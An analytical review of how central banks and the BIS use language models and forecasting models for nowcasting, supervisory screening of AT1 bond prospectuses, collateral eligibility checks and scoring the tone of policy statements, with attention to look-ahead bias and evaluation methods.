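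De Bondt and Sun attribute this to unusually small errors in the benchmarks. Eurostat had not finished revising its figures for those years, and for the second quarter of 2024 the latest figure was still the first estimate. The benchmark's error for that quarter was therefore zero, and any adjustment could only increase it. The nowcasts with the score were also fairly accurate in absolute terms. This explanation is good for the comparison with Eurostat's estimate but less convincing for the staff projections, which were separate from the figures used to measure the errors. A central bank that had started using the score at the end of 2022 because of the earlier results would have had worse nowcasts for two years.

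### Did the model already know the answer?

GPT-4o scored the report for October 2008 after training on text describing the recession that followed. This creates a risk of look-ahead bias, even if the model recalls no GDP figures. It might score an ambiguous report slightly lower because it associates the date with a crisis. The prompt also required the model to identify the month and year of the report it was scoring.

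De Bondt and Sun did not test for this. They never mention look-ahead bias or state when the model's training data end. Their prompt began by telling the model to clear all prior contexts, but that can at most make it disregard earlier conversation. What it learned in training stays in its weights. André, Bessec and Goulby (2025), in *LLMs vs. econometric models for nowcasting GDP growth*, give June 2024 as the training cutoff of the GPT-4o version they used. If de Bondt and Sun used the same version, no quarter in their sample began after the cutoff. Their test was "out-of-sample" for β, which they estimated on earlier years only, but not for the language model that produced the scores.

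Some of the results would look much the same with or without the bias. The score helped to predict the next quarter's diffusion index, but the index did not help to predict the score. The text may contain early signals, but a model that had learned what happened next would produce the same pattern. The poor results for 2023 and 2024 are also ambiguous, because when the model was trained there was less text about those years than about earlier ones, and the revised GDP figures did not yet exist.

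There is some evidence against a strong bias, since the scores for late 2019 showed no sign of the pandemic. A model also probably relies less on memorized outcomes when it is reading a report than when it has to forecast without one. But even a weak bias could matter, because an 8% gain over the staff projections requires removing only about 15% of their squared error.

### What a model recalls about the economy

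In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) measured how much economic history a model can reproduce. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, for US figures going back to the 1940s. The model had no internet access. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

Its recall of unemployment and inflation was remarkably good. For the 2010s, the RMSE was 0.07 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.15 for inflation. It did much worse on GDP growth, with an RMSE of 1.07 points at an annual rate. It followed booms and recessions but missed many quarterly swings. Errors on most series roughly doubled over the year before the training cutoff, probably because less had been written about recent events. If GPT-4o has the same pattern, memory would have helped de Bondt and Sun's scores less in the last years of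 their sample, which is when the gains disappeared.

The model also mixed up first and revised estimates of GDP growth. When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figure, its answers behaved like a weighted average, with 59% on the revised figure and 41% on the first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the revised figure still had a weight of 34%. A forecaster working at the time would not have had the revisions. This matters for the ECB study because the score's larger gain there came from predicting revisions.

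A further test looked for traces of the following quarter. Let ε_t be actual growth minus the model's recalled growth for quarter t, and let ω_{t+1} be the next quarter's surprise:

ω_{t+1} = y_{t+1} − (professional forecasters' prediction of y_{t+1}, made in quarter t)

Nobody could have known this surprise in quarter t, so the model's errors should be unrelated to it if the model ignored later data as instructed. A simple regression showed no relationship, but one appeared after Crane and colleagues controlled for current and recent growth and forecasters' expectations. For 1990–2024, excluding 2020, a surprise of one percentage point in the next quarter was associated with a recalled figure about 0.16 points higher for the current quarter. They call the evidence preliminary because the result depends on these controls and on the professional forecasts being reasonably efficient.

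Crane and colleagues also asked the model which month's data was the latest available for 13 economic indicators on each day of a 60-week period from January 2014. On 20.2% of days, more than half of its answers for at least one indicator named a month whose data had not yet been published. No single indicator had this problem on more than 7% of days, but the errors fell on different days for different indicators, which raised the combined share. The model missed releases that were already out even more often. When the researchers told it to be less cautious, its answers improved for construction spending but got worse for inflation.

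A language model cannot reliably follow an instruction such as "use only information available on 15 February". Crane and colleagues gave a model this kind of instruction and asked it for forecasts one quarter ahead. The forecasts were only modestly less accurate than its answers with full hindsight, and often better than those of professional forecasters. Some of that accuracy may be real skill, but a test on past data cannot show how much.

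### Five remedies

Telling the model to ignore later events is the easiest remedy but also the weakest. Researchers often check whether it worked by looking for mentions of the pandemic in forecasts dated 2019. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChatMacro* that a model may find a famous event much easier to recognise and exclude than an ordinary economic figure. A model can therefore pass the check by leaving out the pandemic, yet still adjust its forecast towards the inflation rate it has memorised.

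Another approach is to remove dates and names, as some researchers have done with company accounts and earnings calls, so that the model must rely more on the text. But a survey report is hard to disguise. One that mentions lockdowns and a record fall in services can only come from the spring of 2020, and removing those words would remove the information that the model is supposed to score. In *Fake Date Tests*, published by the Bank of Russia, Eliseev and Seleznev ask whether models' accuracy on past data can be trusted, and examine forecasts of US interest rates, inflation and GDP growth. A false date could also be useful in the ECB's case. If GPT-4o gave the same report a lower score when it was dated 2008 instead of 2017, the date would be affecting the score. An unchanged score would be less informative, because the model might recognise the real period from the text and ignore the false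 date.

Testing only on periods after the training cutoff removes the main source of the bias, but it leaves few observations. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an RMSE calculated from n quarters has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√(2n). Nine quarters passed between June 2024 and September 2026, so the uncertainty is about 24%, more than the gain that de Bondt and Sun reported. Comparing two nowcasts for the same quarters is more precise because they share much of their error, but nine quarters of ordinary growth would still provide little evidence of how they would perform in the next recession. The cutoff may also be unclear. Alam and colleagues found that OpenAI had given two dates for GPT-4 Turbo, April and December 2023, and providers can update a model after release.

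Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a chosen date. If the training texts are dated correctly, they contain no information about later events. But Crane and colleagues note that these models are much smaller and less capable than commercial ones. If one of them scored the PMI reports and produced no gain, we wouldn't know whether GPT-4o's gain had come from memory or from better interpretation of the reports. An older commercial model is a partial substitute. *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, a Bank of England working paper, found that GPT models with later release dates reported higher perceived inflation, which made them unsuitable for simulating surveys from an earlier period. A newer model can therefore be a worse choice for a test on past data, even if it interprets text better.

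The strongest test is to record forecasts before the outcome exists. Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour, from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, to forecast US inflation for the current month and the next 12. They later gave the same model similar prompts dated from January 2019 to April 2024, telling it each time not to use information released after the prompt's date. With these backdated prompts, its estimates for the current month followed inflation closely through the surge of 2021–22 and were nearly as accurate as the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's nowcast. The estimates became much less accurate after April 2023, and the live forecasts were poor, even though inflation was by then far more stable and should have been easier to predict. The longer-range forecasts hardly responded to changes in inflation.

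Look-ahead bias probably explains only part of this difference. For a date in 2021, the model could draw on training text about the months just before, as a real forecaster would. In 2025 it had no information about later months, and it also lacked information about recent ones because Alam and colleagues did not supply current data. The ECB's method provides recent information by giving the model a new report each month. A live trial of this method would need only a fixed prompt, a fixed model and a record of each score on the day the report appears. However, it would take years, and the provider might withdraw the model before the trial produced a result.

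### Language models against econometric models

De Bondt and Sun used a language model to improve an existing nowcast, while André and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace conventional nowcasting models. They asked GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for French GDP growth in each quarter from 2010 to 2023, without giving them any data. They compared the answers with nowcasts from two statistical models that the Banque de France uses each month. One is a regression on the bank's survey of manufacturers. The other condenses 60 monthly series, such as industrial production and share prices, into a few common factors.

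Without the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021, the language models had an RMSE of about 0.20 percentage points, and the bank's models were more accurate. The bank's models had the clearest advantage in the second and third months of the quarter, when they had more survey data. This result is fairly reliable, because any look-ahead bias would have helped the language models. The language models did better when prompted in English than in French, although the question was about France.

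When the pandemic was included, the ranking reversed, and the best language models had an RMSE of about 1, compared with 2.9 for the bank's models. André and colleagues conclude that language models may be more useful in a crisis. But the Banque de France did not use either of its two models during the pandemic, because one performed badly and the other did not exist yet. Its economists relied instead on fast-moving indicators for each sector. The language models' training data also covered the pandemic.

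André and colleagues looked for leaks of later information and found none. The models' comments dated December 2019 and January 2020 dealt with strikes and protests, and pandemic terms became common only from February, much as in the French press. However, Alam and colleagues consider this kind of test, on a famous event, weak. The models also predicted the first release of GDP better than the revised figure, which André and colleagues read as a sign that the models were not using today's data. But Crane and colleagues' results suggest that a model that was partly remembering would also do better on the first release. For the 2010s, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled first releases of US GDP about twice as accurately as revised figures, presumably because the news covers first releases more.

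Adding the four quarters of 2024 did not change the ranking either. But the three models' stated training cutoffs fell between June and October 2024, so most of those quarters had begun by then, and four quarters have little effect on a 14-year average. In another check, André and colleagues estimated the econometric models on the whole period, so that these models also used later data. Outside the pandemic, this increased the survey-based model's advantage.

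### BISTRO, a model trained on numbers

The techniques behind language models can also produce forecasts without using any text. *Introducing BISTRO* (Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the BIS built to forecast economic time series, which are figures recorded at regular intervals. BISTRO predicts the next 32-day block of a series from earlier blocks, much as a language model predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Users can also have it draw on other series, such as oil prices. The BIS started from MOIRAI, a general forecasting model trained on 27 billion observations. Only about 0.1% of these concerned economics or finance, and MOIRAI did poorly on economic data. The BIS then trained it further on 4,925 economic series from 63 economies.

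Koyuncu and colleagues compared BISTRO with a simple benchmark, an AR(1), which predicts that a variable will return gradually to its average. If growth averages 2%, is now 4% and closes half the gap each period, the next two forecasts are 3% and 2.5%. BISTRO's RMSE for GDP growth one quarter ahead was 0.79 times the benchmark's for the typical country. The ratio was 0.71 for the euro area but 1.31 for the United States, where the benchmark was clearly better. The typical ratio rose to 1.44 for GDP growth four quarters ahead, and was 1.17 for inflation one month ahead. BISTRO is therefore useful for some countries and horizons, and a central bank would have to check its accuracy for the ones it forecasts. The paper does not compare BISTRO with staff projections or with the detailed models that central banks use for nowcasting, which are harder to beat than an AR(1).

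The BIS's main illustration is the rise in US inflation in 2021. From June of that year, BISTRO predicted that high inflation would last, while the AR(1) and MOIRAI predicted a quick decline. However, BISTRO's training data included 2021. The *BISTRO* (2026) article in the BIS's quarterly review, written for a wider audience, discloses this in a footnote. Koyuncu and colleagues argue that BISTRO had not memorised the episode, because the training data never labelled the series as inflation and the forecasts did not match the actual path exactly. That rules out perfect recall, but not the imprecise recall that Crane and colleagues found in Claude, or the possibility that training on this very surge led BISTRO to predict that such surges persist.

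The comparison with the AR(1) is sounder, because the BIS kept the test years of 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023 onwards out of the training data. Some hindsight remains, because BISTRO's forecasts for 2005 use patterns learned partly from the financial crisis and the pandemic, which had not happened yet. Only the test period from 2023 onwards comes after all the training data. BISTRO's data preparation also does not account for revisions, which matter for GDP, so a test may use a revised figure that was not available at the time of the forecast.

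The BIS could exclude those years because it controls BISTRO's training data, whereas De Bondt and Sun could not remove 2008 from GPT-4o. A central bank that wants to know how BISTRO would have handled a particular recession can train a version without data from that recession, but the large differences between countries show that a good result for one economy may not carry over to another. The BIS has published the model for anyone to use, so forecasts at different central banks may share its errors.

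BISTRO also cannot read a manager's comment or explain why growth is slowing. It predicts from past correlations, and central banks have usually raised interest rates when inflation was high. If a user asks what would happen under a higher policy rate, BISTRO therefore predicts higher inflation, even though a central bank would raise the rate to reduce inflation.

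## Checking bank documents against capital rules: the Bank for International Settlements

BISTRO works only with numbers, but the BIS has also tried language models on legal texts. In *Supervisory screening with large language models* (BIS Bulletin 134, August 2026), Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro compare capital rules with prospectuses, the documents that set out the terms of a bond. The procedure gives supervisors a ranked list of passages where a prospectus departs from the rules, and leaves them to decide which departures matter. Perez-Cruz and colleagues say the method needs more testing before routine use.

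### Bonds that absorb losses

The prospectuses are for Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, a form of debt that banks can count towards their capital under Basel III, the international rules agreed after the 2008 financial crisis. AT1 bonds have no repayment date, and the bank can cancel an interest payment without defaulting or having to make it up later. In a crisis, the bank writes the bonds off or converts them into shares, so bondholders bear part of the bank's losses.

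Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and owes 92 to depositors and other creditors and 2 to AT1 investors. The remaining 6 belongs to the shareholders and is called equity. If the bank loses 4 on bad loans, its equity falls to 2. Writing off the AT1 bonds removes a debt of 2 and raises equity to 4. But the write-off brings in no cash, so it does not directly help a bank whose depositors are withdrawing their money. The first court ruling on Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds depended on this difference between capital and cash.

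Perez-Cruz and colleagues sort the terms of an AT1 bond into four groups. Mechanical triggers set the capital ratio at which investors start to bear losses. Point-of-non-viability terms describe when an authority can impose losses because it judges that the bank cannot survive by itself. Coupon terms govern the cancellation of interest, and hierarchy terms determine whether shareholders or AT1 investors lose money first.

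Most prospectuses add detail to the rules or use an option the rules allow. A few contain wording that changes how a rule works, and investors can hold the bank to that wording because the prospectus is part of their contract. The wording may have no effect for years, until an authority needs to impose losses over a weekend.

### Five runs and five labels

For each comparison, an analyst gives the model the full set of rules, the prospectus and a structured prompt. The model matches provisions on the same subject, quotes both passages word for word and explains the difference. It also gives each difference one of five labels. Perez-Cruz and colleagues illustrate the labels with simplified cases in their *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134*.

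| Label | What the rule provides | What the prospectus provides |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Investors bear losses before the bank receives public support | The same, but only if the support improves the bank's capital adequacy |
| Expansion | The write-down covers the amount originally lent | It also covers interest that has built up but not been paid |
| Omission | The write-down happens without delay and within one month | It happens within one month |
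| Ambiguity | The write-down is permanent, with one narrow exception | It can happen "whether or not on a permanent basis" |
| Contradiction | Shareholders need not lose their money first | Shareholders must lose their money first |

A label describes how two texts differ but does not establish that the bank has broken a rule. The categories also overlap. Perez-Cruz and colleagues define a narrowing as adding a condition that the rule does not impose. That label would also fit the last example, which requires shareholders to lose their money first. The prompt defines an omission more broadly than the Bulletin does, by including cases where the prospectus covers something that the rules leave out. Supervisors should therefore give more weight to the quoted passages than to the label.

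The prompt requires the model to use only the documents supplied, to include findings even if they seem minor, and to explain how each difference would matter under stress. The model will therefore report trivial differences, each with a plausible explanation of why it could be serious. A supervisor has to judge how important each difference is without relying on that explanation.

Because the same prompt can give different answers, Perez-Cruz and colleagues ran it five times for each prospectus, with no run given the output of another. They then merged equivalent findings and ranked them by how many runs produced them. They applied the procedure to ten European banks whose failure could damage the global financial system: six in the European Union, three in the United Kingdom and one in Switzerland.

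The 50 runs produced 576 findings, which came down to 193 distinct candidates after merging.

| Number of runs in which a candidate appeared | Candidates |
|---|---|
| One | 56 |
| Two | 31 |
| Three | 27 |
| Four | 34 |
| Five | 45 |

Multiplying each count by its number of runs gives 560 findings, so the other 16 were presumably repeats within a run. Perez-Cruz and colleagues kept the 79 candidates that appeared in at least four runs, about eight per bank. This reduction depends on how they merged equivalent findings, but they do not explain how they judged equivalence. A candidate would rank too high if it combined two different problems in the same clause, and two descriptions of one problem could both fall below the threshold if they were not merged.

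About two thirds of the 79 flagged differences concern mechanical triggers or the point of non-viability. Narrowings were the most common type in Switzerland, expansions in the United Kingdom and omissions in the European Union. These patterns are weak evidence of which jurisdiction's banks write better prospectuses, because the Swiss results come from a single bank and nobody has yet judged which of the differences matter.

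### Credit Suisse: a clause that reached the courts

Perez-Cruz and colleagues tried the procedure on two banks whose AT1 bonds had ended in disputes, to see whether it could find differences that matter. Article 29 of the Swiss Capital Adequacy Ordinance requires the terms of an AT1 bond to allow a full write-off or conversion at the latest before the bank receives public support, or when the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, orders it to avert insolvency. The prospectus for $2.5 billion of notes that Credit Suisse issued in June 2014 was narrower, because public support triggered a write-off only if it improved the bank's capital adequacy or was about to do so. The model flagged this condition as a narrowing in all five runs.

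In March 2023, Credit Suisse received extraordinary liquidity assistance (emergency access to cash). On 19 March, FINMA ordered the bank to write off all its AT1 bonds, with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs, as part of its takeover by UBS. FINMA argued that the assistance met the prospectus's condition for a write-off. About 3,000 complainants appealed, in some 360 cases.

The Swiss Federal Administrative Court decided the first case on 1 October 2025 and revoked FINMA's order. It found that the event described in the prospectus had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the public measures provided only liquidity (Federal Administrative Court, *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). It also held that no law gave FINMA a sufficient basis for the order, and that the emergency provision FINMA had partly relied on was unconstitutional.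 The court did not decide whether to reverse the write-off, and it suspended the other cases.

The model had thus found the clause that the contractual half of the ruling depended on. Lawyers still disagree about what the clause means. *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), a commentary on the Swiss banking law site cdbf.ch, reports that the court read it narrowly, partly because unclear wording counts against the party that drafted it. The court also cited an email from the afternoon of 19 March in which Credit Suisse stated that the terms did not allow a write-off. The commentary objects that the market had lost confidence in the bank, that this loss of confidence would sooner or later have used up the bank's capital, and that the merger in effect supplied new capital from UBS.

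FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and UBS said it would appeal too, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Says It Should Face No Liability on Credit Suisse AT1 Ruling* (2025). In March 2026 the Supreme Court refused three investors access to confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS, as Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026) reported. Bondholders also lost an appeal in the United States in July, where the court held that Switzerland had acted as a regulator, not a private market participant, according to Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026).

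The main case was still pending on 22 October 2026, when Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) discussed how a related ruling might affect it. finews.com's *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had just overturned another decision of the same lower court and held that the government lawfully cancelled bonuses for Credit Suisse managers. According to Bilanz, the judges found that the lower court had interpreted the law too narrowly. This finding may help FINMA on the question of its legal powers, but the bonus case did not involve the wording of a prospectus.

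Even a correct flag might not have prevented the dispute. AT1 bonds count as capital only with FINMA's agreement, so FINMA had presumably accepted the wording in 2014. A reviewer who saw the flag that year would still have had to imagine a rescue in which the bank needed cash while it met its capital requirements. Comparing a rule with a prospectus also could not have revealed the constitutional problem, because it was in an emergency provision that the government wrote in 2023.

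### Yes Bank: a rule that changed after the bond was sold

The second test used three AT1 bonds that India's Yes Bank issued in 2013, 2016 and 2017. When the bank sold the first, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) required shareholders to absorb losses before AT1 investors did. The RBI dropped that requirement in 2015. The two later bonds followed the new rules, but the 2013 bond kept its old terms.

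Perez-Cruz and colleagues compared all three prospectuses with the rules in force in 2020. The model reported a contradiction in the 2013 prospectus in all five runs and did not report it for the other two. The two later bonds were a useful control because the same bank issued them and the main relevant difference was the clause. The 2013 prospectus had complied with the rules when the bank issued the bond, so a reported contradiction does not prove a breach.

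In March 2020 the RBI placed Yes Bank under a moratorium and approved a rescue by State Bank of India and other investors. The 2016 and 2017 bonds, worth 84.15 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion), were written off, while the 2013 bond, which the clause protected, survived. Until 2019, investors had accepted almost the same yield on all three, which suggests they gave the extra protection little thought until the bank was in trouble. A supervisor with a list of such differences in terms would have known earlier that the bonds might not all absorb losses in the same way.

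### Did the model recognise the cases?

Both disputes were public years before GPT-5.5 Pro existed, so the tests are open to look-ahead bias. The model might also have found the cases by searching the internet. Perez-Cruz and colleagues therefore removed names, dates and other direct identifiers from the documents. But, as with the survey reports, the model could still recognise the case from the remaining text.

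Perez-Cruz had encountered this problem earlier with Hyun Song Shin in *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models* (BIS Bulletin 83, January 2024). They gave GPT-4 a well-known logic puzzle about a girl's birthday. It solved the original version but failed when they changed incidental details such as the names and dates, which suggested that it was relying on a solution it had seen in training. Newer models are much better at such puzzles, but changing the input is still a good way to check whether an answer depends on the input.

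For the 2026 study, Perez-Cruz and colleagues changed the legal substance in two separate tests. In the first, they removed the capital adequacy condition from the Credit Suisse prospectus so that it matched the rule. In the second, they kept the original prospectus and added the condition to the rule. The finding disappeared both times. They repeated the tests with the Yes Bank clause and got the same result. They left the banks' names in the documents, which made the tests harder to pass, because a model repeating memorized information about Credit Suisse would probably have reported the old problem.

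The edits are good evidence that the model does not report the difference when it is absent, but weaker evidence that it would find an equally subtle difference in an unfamiliar prospectus. A model that has learned which clause caused the trouble at Credit Suisse may examine that clause more carefully, find a real difference in the original text and correctly find none in the edited one. Researchers could test for this by inserting a similar condition into a prospectus that has never been in the news and counting the runs in which the model detects it.

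These two known cases, like the HKMA's four periods of stress, provide no evidence about false alarms. Perez-Cruz and colleagues do not report how many other candidates the model returned for these prospectuses. Among the ten large banks, an average of four or five candidates per bank appeared in all five runs. If the Credit Suisse prospectus was typical, the decisive clause would have tied for first place with several other candidates.

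### Recurrence is not correctness

Repeating a prompt removes errors that come and go. If the model reports a candidate with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it appears in at least four of five is

P = 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The first term covers the five ways of finding it in exactly four runs, and the second covers finding it in all five. The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

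| Candidate | Chance in each run | Appears at least once | Appears in at least four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional false finding | 20% | 67% | 0.7% |
| Real but subtle difference | 50% | 97% | 19% |
| Systematic misreading | 95% | Almost 100% | 98% |

The threshold almost always removes the occasional false finding, but it also discards the real but subtle difference four times out of five. The systematic misreading nearly always passes and appears at the top of the list, with the strongest apparent support. All five runs use the same model, prompt and documents, so a mistake in any of these will recur. For example, if the analyst leaves out a regulation that permits a certain clause, every run is likely to flag that clause as a departure from the rules.

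Five runs may miss some differences entirely. If the model has a 5% chance of detecting a clause in each run, all five runs will miss it 77% of the time. In the actual results, 56 candidates appeared only once, or about 11 for each round of ten banks, so a sixth round would probably have added around ten new ones. It is unknown whether any of these would have been important.

A second model from another company might catch some of the systematic errors if it does not make the same ones. Perez-Cruz and colleagues say their prompt works with other advanced models, though results will vary with the model's abilities, but they report results only for GPT-5.5 Pro.

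As with the HKMA's transcripts, measuring correctness requires experts to review the documents without seeing the model's list. Precision is the share of flagged differences that the experts consider material, and recall is the share of all material differences that the model flagged. Suppose experts found 20 material differences in the ten prospectuses, and 15 of them were among the 79 candidates. Precision would be 15/79, or 19%, and recall 15/20, or 75%. The five missed differences would be a greater concern than the low precision, because reviewers can quickly check each flag by reading a pair of short passages.

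Perez-Cruz and colleagues measured neither figure. They acknowledge that authorities would need both before using the procedure routinely, to choose the recurrence threshold and decide how much of each document people must still read in full.

### The Bundesbank's check of collateral

A study of a similar task at Germany's central bank, the Deutsche Bundesbank, does report precision and recall. Commercial banks that borrow from the Bundesbank must pledge securities as collateral, which it can sell if they fail to repay. Staff check each security's prospectus against eligibility rules. In 2023, when hundreds of scanned prospectuses arrived every month, Hänig, Schlösser and colleagues described an earlier system for this task in *NLP-based Decision Support System for Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*. That system learned from hand-labelled examples to mark relevant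 phrases.

Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026), in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, replaced it with general language models that needed no such training. They tested two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's smaller Command-R, on six criteria that a security must meet to be eligible, including the currency, the type of interest payment and whether other debts rank ahead of it.

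For criteria such as currency, the model first extracts the relevant value together with a quotation, then judges whether the value meets the criterion using only what it extracted. In one example, the model extracted a principal amount of "up to EUR 10.000" (10,000 euros) and accepted it on the grounds that "up to" limited the size of the issue and did not make the amount variable. An ordinary computer program then combines the six results. Separating extraction from judgment makes it harder for the model to base its decision on prior information about the issuer. The BIS's single prompt addresses this risk only with an instruction.

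| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, 2023 | 70% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 80% |
| Command-R | 91% | 82% |

Precision is the share of securities the system accepted that were eligible, and recall is the share of eligible securities that it accepted. People marked up 145 prospectuses, most of them twice, to provide the correct answers. About 71% of the marked documents were eligible, so a system that accepted everything would have a precision of about 71%. The language models did much better, but roughly one in ten of the securities they accepted should have been rejected. The published accuracy figures do not fit the stated numbers of eligible and ineligible documents, so they cannot be used to reliably estimate how many ineligible securities the models accepted.

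The test was easier than the full job in two ways. Hamotskyi and colleagues left out two of the earlier system's eight criteria because there were too few examples. Many securities also refer to a base prospectus, a document of standard terms that the issuer reuses. The system received human annotations of these prospectuses, and the annotations usually overrode the model's findings.

More importantly, the Bundesbank system and the BIS procedure have different outcomes when the model misses something. If the Bundesbank system overlooks the evidence for one criterion, it classifies the security as ineligible, and a person can review the rejection. Hamotskyi and colleagues describe this as a bias towards safety. In the BIS procedure, if GPT-5.5 Pro overlooks a difference between a rule and a prospectus, no flag appears. A supervisor could reduce this risk by turning the BIS task into a checklist,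 where the model must quote the clause that satisfies each requirement and a missing quotation counts as a warning. The checklist would catch omissions well, but an added condition such as Credit Suisse's could still go unnoticed if the model quoted only part of the clause.

Document length may also affect both systems. The German study found that the models did better on shorter prospectuses, even though the longer ones fit within the models' input limits. GPT-5.5 Pro is much newer and stronger, but the BIS procedure gives it a complete prospectus and a complete set of rules at once. Perez-Cruz and colleagues do not report whether it found fewer differences in longer documents.

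### Tools that supervisors share

Perez-Cruz and colleagues suggest using the same procedure to check national capital rules against the Basel standards, or national laws against the international recommendations on money laundering. Many authorities face the same tasks, and some already develop software together. *Gen AI in action* (Hoffmann, El Dimachki and colleagues, 2025) describes how the BIS Innovation Hub's Singapore centre and the Monetary Authority of Singapore run a community of 19 institutions. The community grew out of Project Ellipse, a platform the two began developing in 2021 to combine supervisory data. Members meet every two months and share code in a restricted online repository.

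In June 2024, more than 50 people from 15 institutions spent three and a half days building prototypes with language models. The team from the Philippine central bank, whose task was closest to the BIS's, developed AIHAS, an assistant that answers supervisors' questions and is meant to check bank documents against policies and regulations. A second team worked on summarising banks' reports and disclosures, and a third on selecting news articles by topic. The fourth, which included staff from the Bundesbank and the Bank of Italy, built tools for finding, summarising and answering questions about official documents.

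Hoffmann and colleagues give no accuracy results for any of the four prototypes, so their work shows what supervisors want from language models more than how well the models perform. Sharing code saves each authority from starting from scratch and means that one member's correction can reach all the others, but an undetected fault in a prompt can spread the same way.

The community could be even more useful if its members shared test material. For the comparison that Perez-Cruz and colleagues call for, lawyers and supervisors must read long documents in full and agree on which differences matter, which is expensive for any one authority. Prospectuses and capital rules are mostly public, so several authorities could divide the reading and pool the results. They would have to keep some of the marked documents unpublished, or future models might be trained on the answers.

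## Scoring the tone of policy statements: the Bundesbank's MILA

The tone of a policy statement is harder to establish than whether a prospectus contains a particular condition, because tone depends on the state of the economy and on what readers expected. The Bundesbank measures tone with the Monetary-Intelligent Language Agent (MILA), which labels a text sentence by sentence and turns the labels into a score. *Monetary Policy Communication According to Artificial Intelligence* (Geiger, Kanelis and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff regularly use MILA to review the ECB's communication and to check some speeches by Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel before publication.

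### What word counts miss

A central bank's words can change borrowing costs before the bank changes its interest rate. The ECB began raising rates in July 2022, but financial conditions, as measured by an index, had started to tighten about six months earlier, according to the Bundesbank's *Monetary policy communication according to artificial intelligence* (2025). This was partly because the ECB's statements on inflation had become more hawkish, so traders expected higher rates.

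Economists used to score such statements by hand, which is slow and subjective. Dictionary methods automated the work. A dictionary might class "inflation" together with "rising" as hawkish, and "growth" together with "falling" as dovish, and a program counts the combinations. The same text always gets the same score, and anyone can inspect the list. But a simple dictionary would also count "inflation is no longer rising" as hawkish. It also cannot take account of circumstances. A rise in inflation is good news when inflation is below the ECB's 2% target and bad news when it is above, but the sentence reporting it may be the same in both cases.

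### From a sentence to a score

MILA's published results come from Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. The prompts give the model the role of a central bank economist and include sample answers, each with a short explanation before the label. The answer to one prompt becomes part of the next.

The first prompt extracts the outlook for inflation from the ECB statements that accompany new staff projections four times a year. The second scores the paragraph that announces the interest rate decision. The decision and the outlook for rates can each add or subtract up to 0.3 points, and the remarks on inflation and the general tone up to 0.2 each, so the total lies between −1 and +1. Geiger, Kanelis and colleagues (2026), in *Monetary Policy Communication According to Artificial Intelligence*, give the range of this "Decision Hawk-O-Meter" as −10 to +10, so they presumably multiply the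 total by ten. If the model gives 0.3 for a large rate rise, 0.15 for a hint of further rises, 0.2 for upward risks to inflation and 0 for a neutral tone, the score is 0.65, or 6.5 on the wider scale.

The rest of the statement, which describes the economy, gets a separate score. The model labels each sentence hawkish, dovish or neutral, and a further prompt decides whether a hawkish or dovish sentence is only moderately so. The model also receives the previous sentences, the inflation outlook and the rate decision. An ordinary program then calculates

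score = (H + 0.5·(MH − MD) − D) / (H + MH + MD + D)

where H and D are the numbers of hawkish and dovish sentences, and MH and MD the numbers of moderately hawkish and moderately dovish ones. This score runs from −1 to +1.

In April 2025 the ECB said that more spending on defence and infrastructure "could also raise inflation through its effect on aggregate demand". MILA labelled the sentence hawkish. Suppose the rest of the statement has 3 hawkish, 2 moderately hawkish, 2 moderately dovish, 2 dovish and 15 neutral sentences. The score is then (4 + 0 − 2)/10 = 0.2. When Geiger and colleagues had MILA assess the same sentence as if inflation were below target, it changed the label to moderately hawkish, which would reduce the score to 0.15.

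MILA also calculates a sentiment score, which measures whether a text presents good or bad news. The score is the number of positive sentences minus the number of negative ones, divided by their sum. The change of context turned the sentence on defence spending from negative to positive, although it stayed on the hawkish side. Because the context affects every later label, a mistake in the first prompt can shift the score.

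Neutral sentences have no effect on either score. A statement with 1 hawkish sentence and 30 neutral ones scores +1, the same as a statement that is hawkish throughout. In *Reading Copom's Tone*, Santos (2026) uses an index for statements by Brazil's rate-setting committee that counts neutral sentences in the denominator and weights the others by how strong their wording is. The committee's statement of August 2026 had 8 hawkish, 2 dovish and 9 neutral sentences and scored 0.23. MILA's formula would give 0.6 for the same counts if none of the labels were moderate, so scores from different tools are not comparable even when the tools label every sentence the same way.

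### How far to trust the labels

MILA gives a reason for each label so a person can check it. The reasons are useful but not always accurate. In October 2024 the ECB said that domestic inflation was still elevated because wage pressures remained strong. MILA labelled this hawkish because it "explicitly refers to upside risks to price stability". The sentence implies such risks but doesn't mention them. The label is still reasonable, but a reviewer who reads only the explanation would misunderstand what the ECB said.

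Geiger and colleagues (in the 2026 presentation) tested MILA on sentences that people had already labelled. It got 84% of the policy stance labels right, compared with 43% for a dictionary, and 96% of the sentiment labels, compared with 76% for another dictionary. The stance test used minutes from central banks in Eastern Europe, not ECB statements. Its sentences also came without context, so it didn't test MILA's use of context, which is supposed to be the model's main advantage over a dictionary. The team was still working on a suitable test for the euro area.

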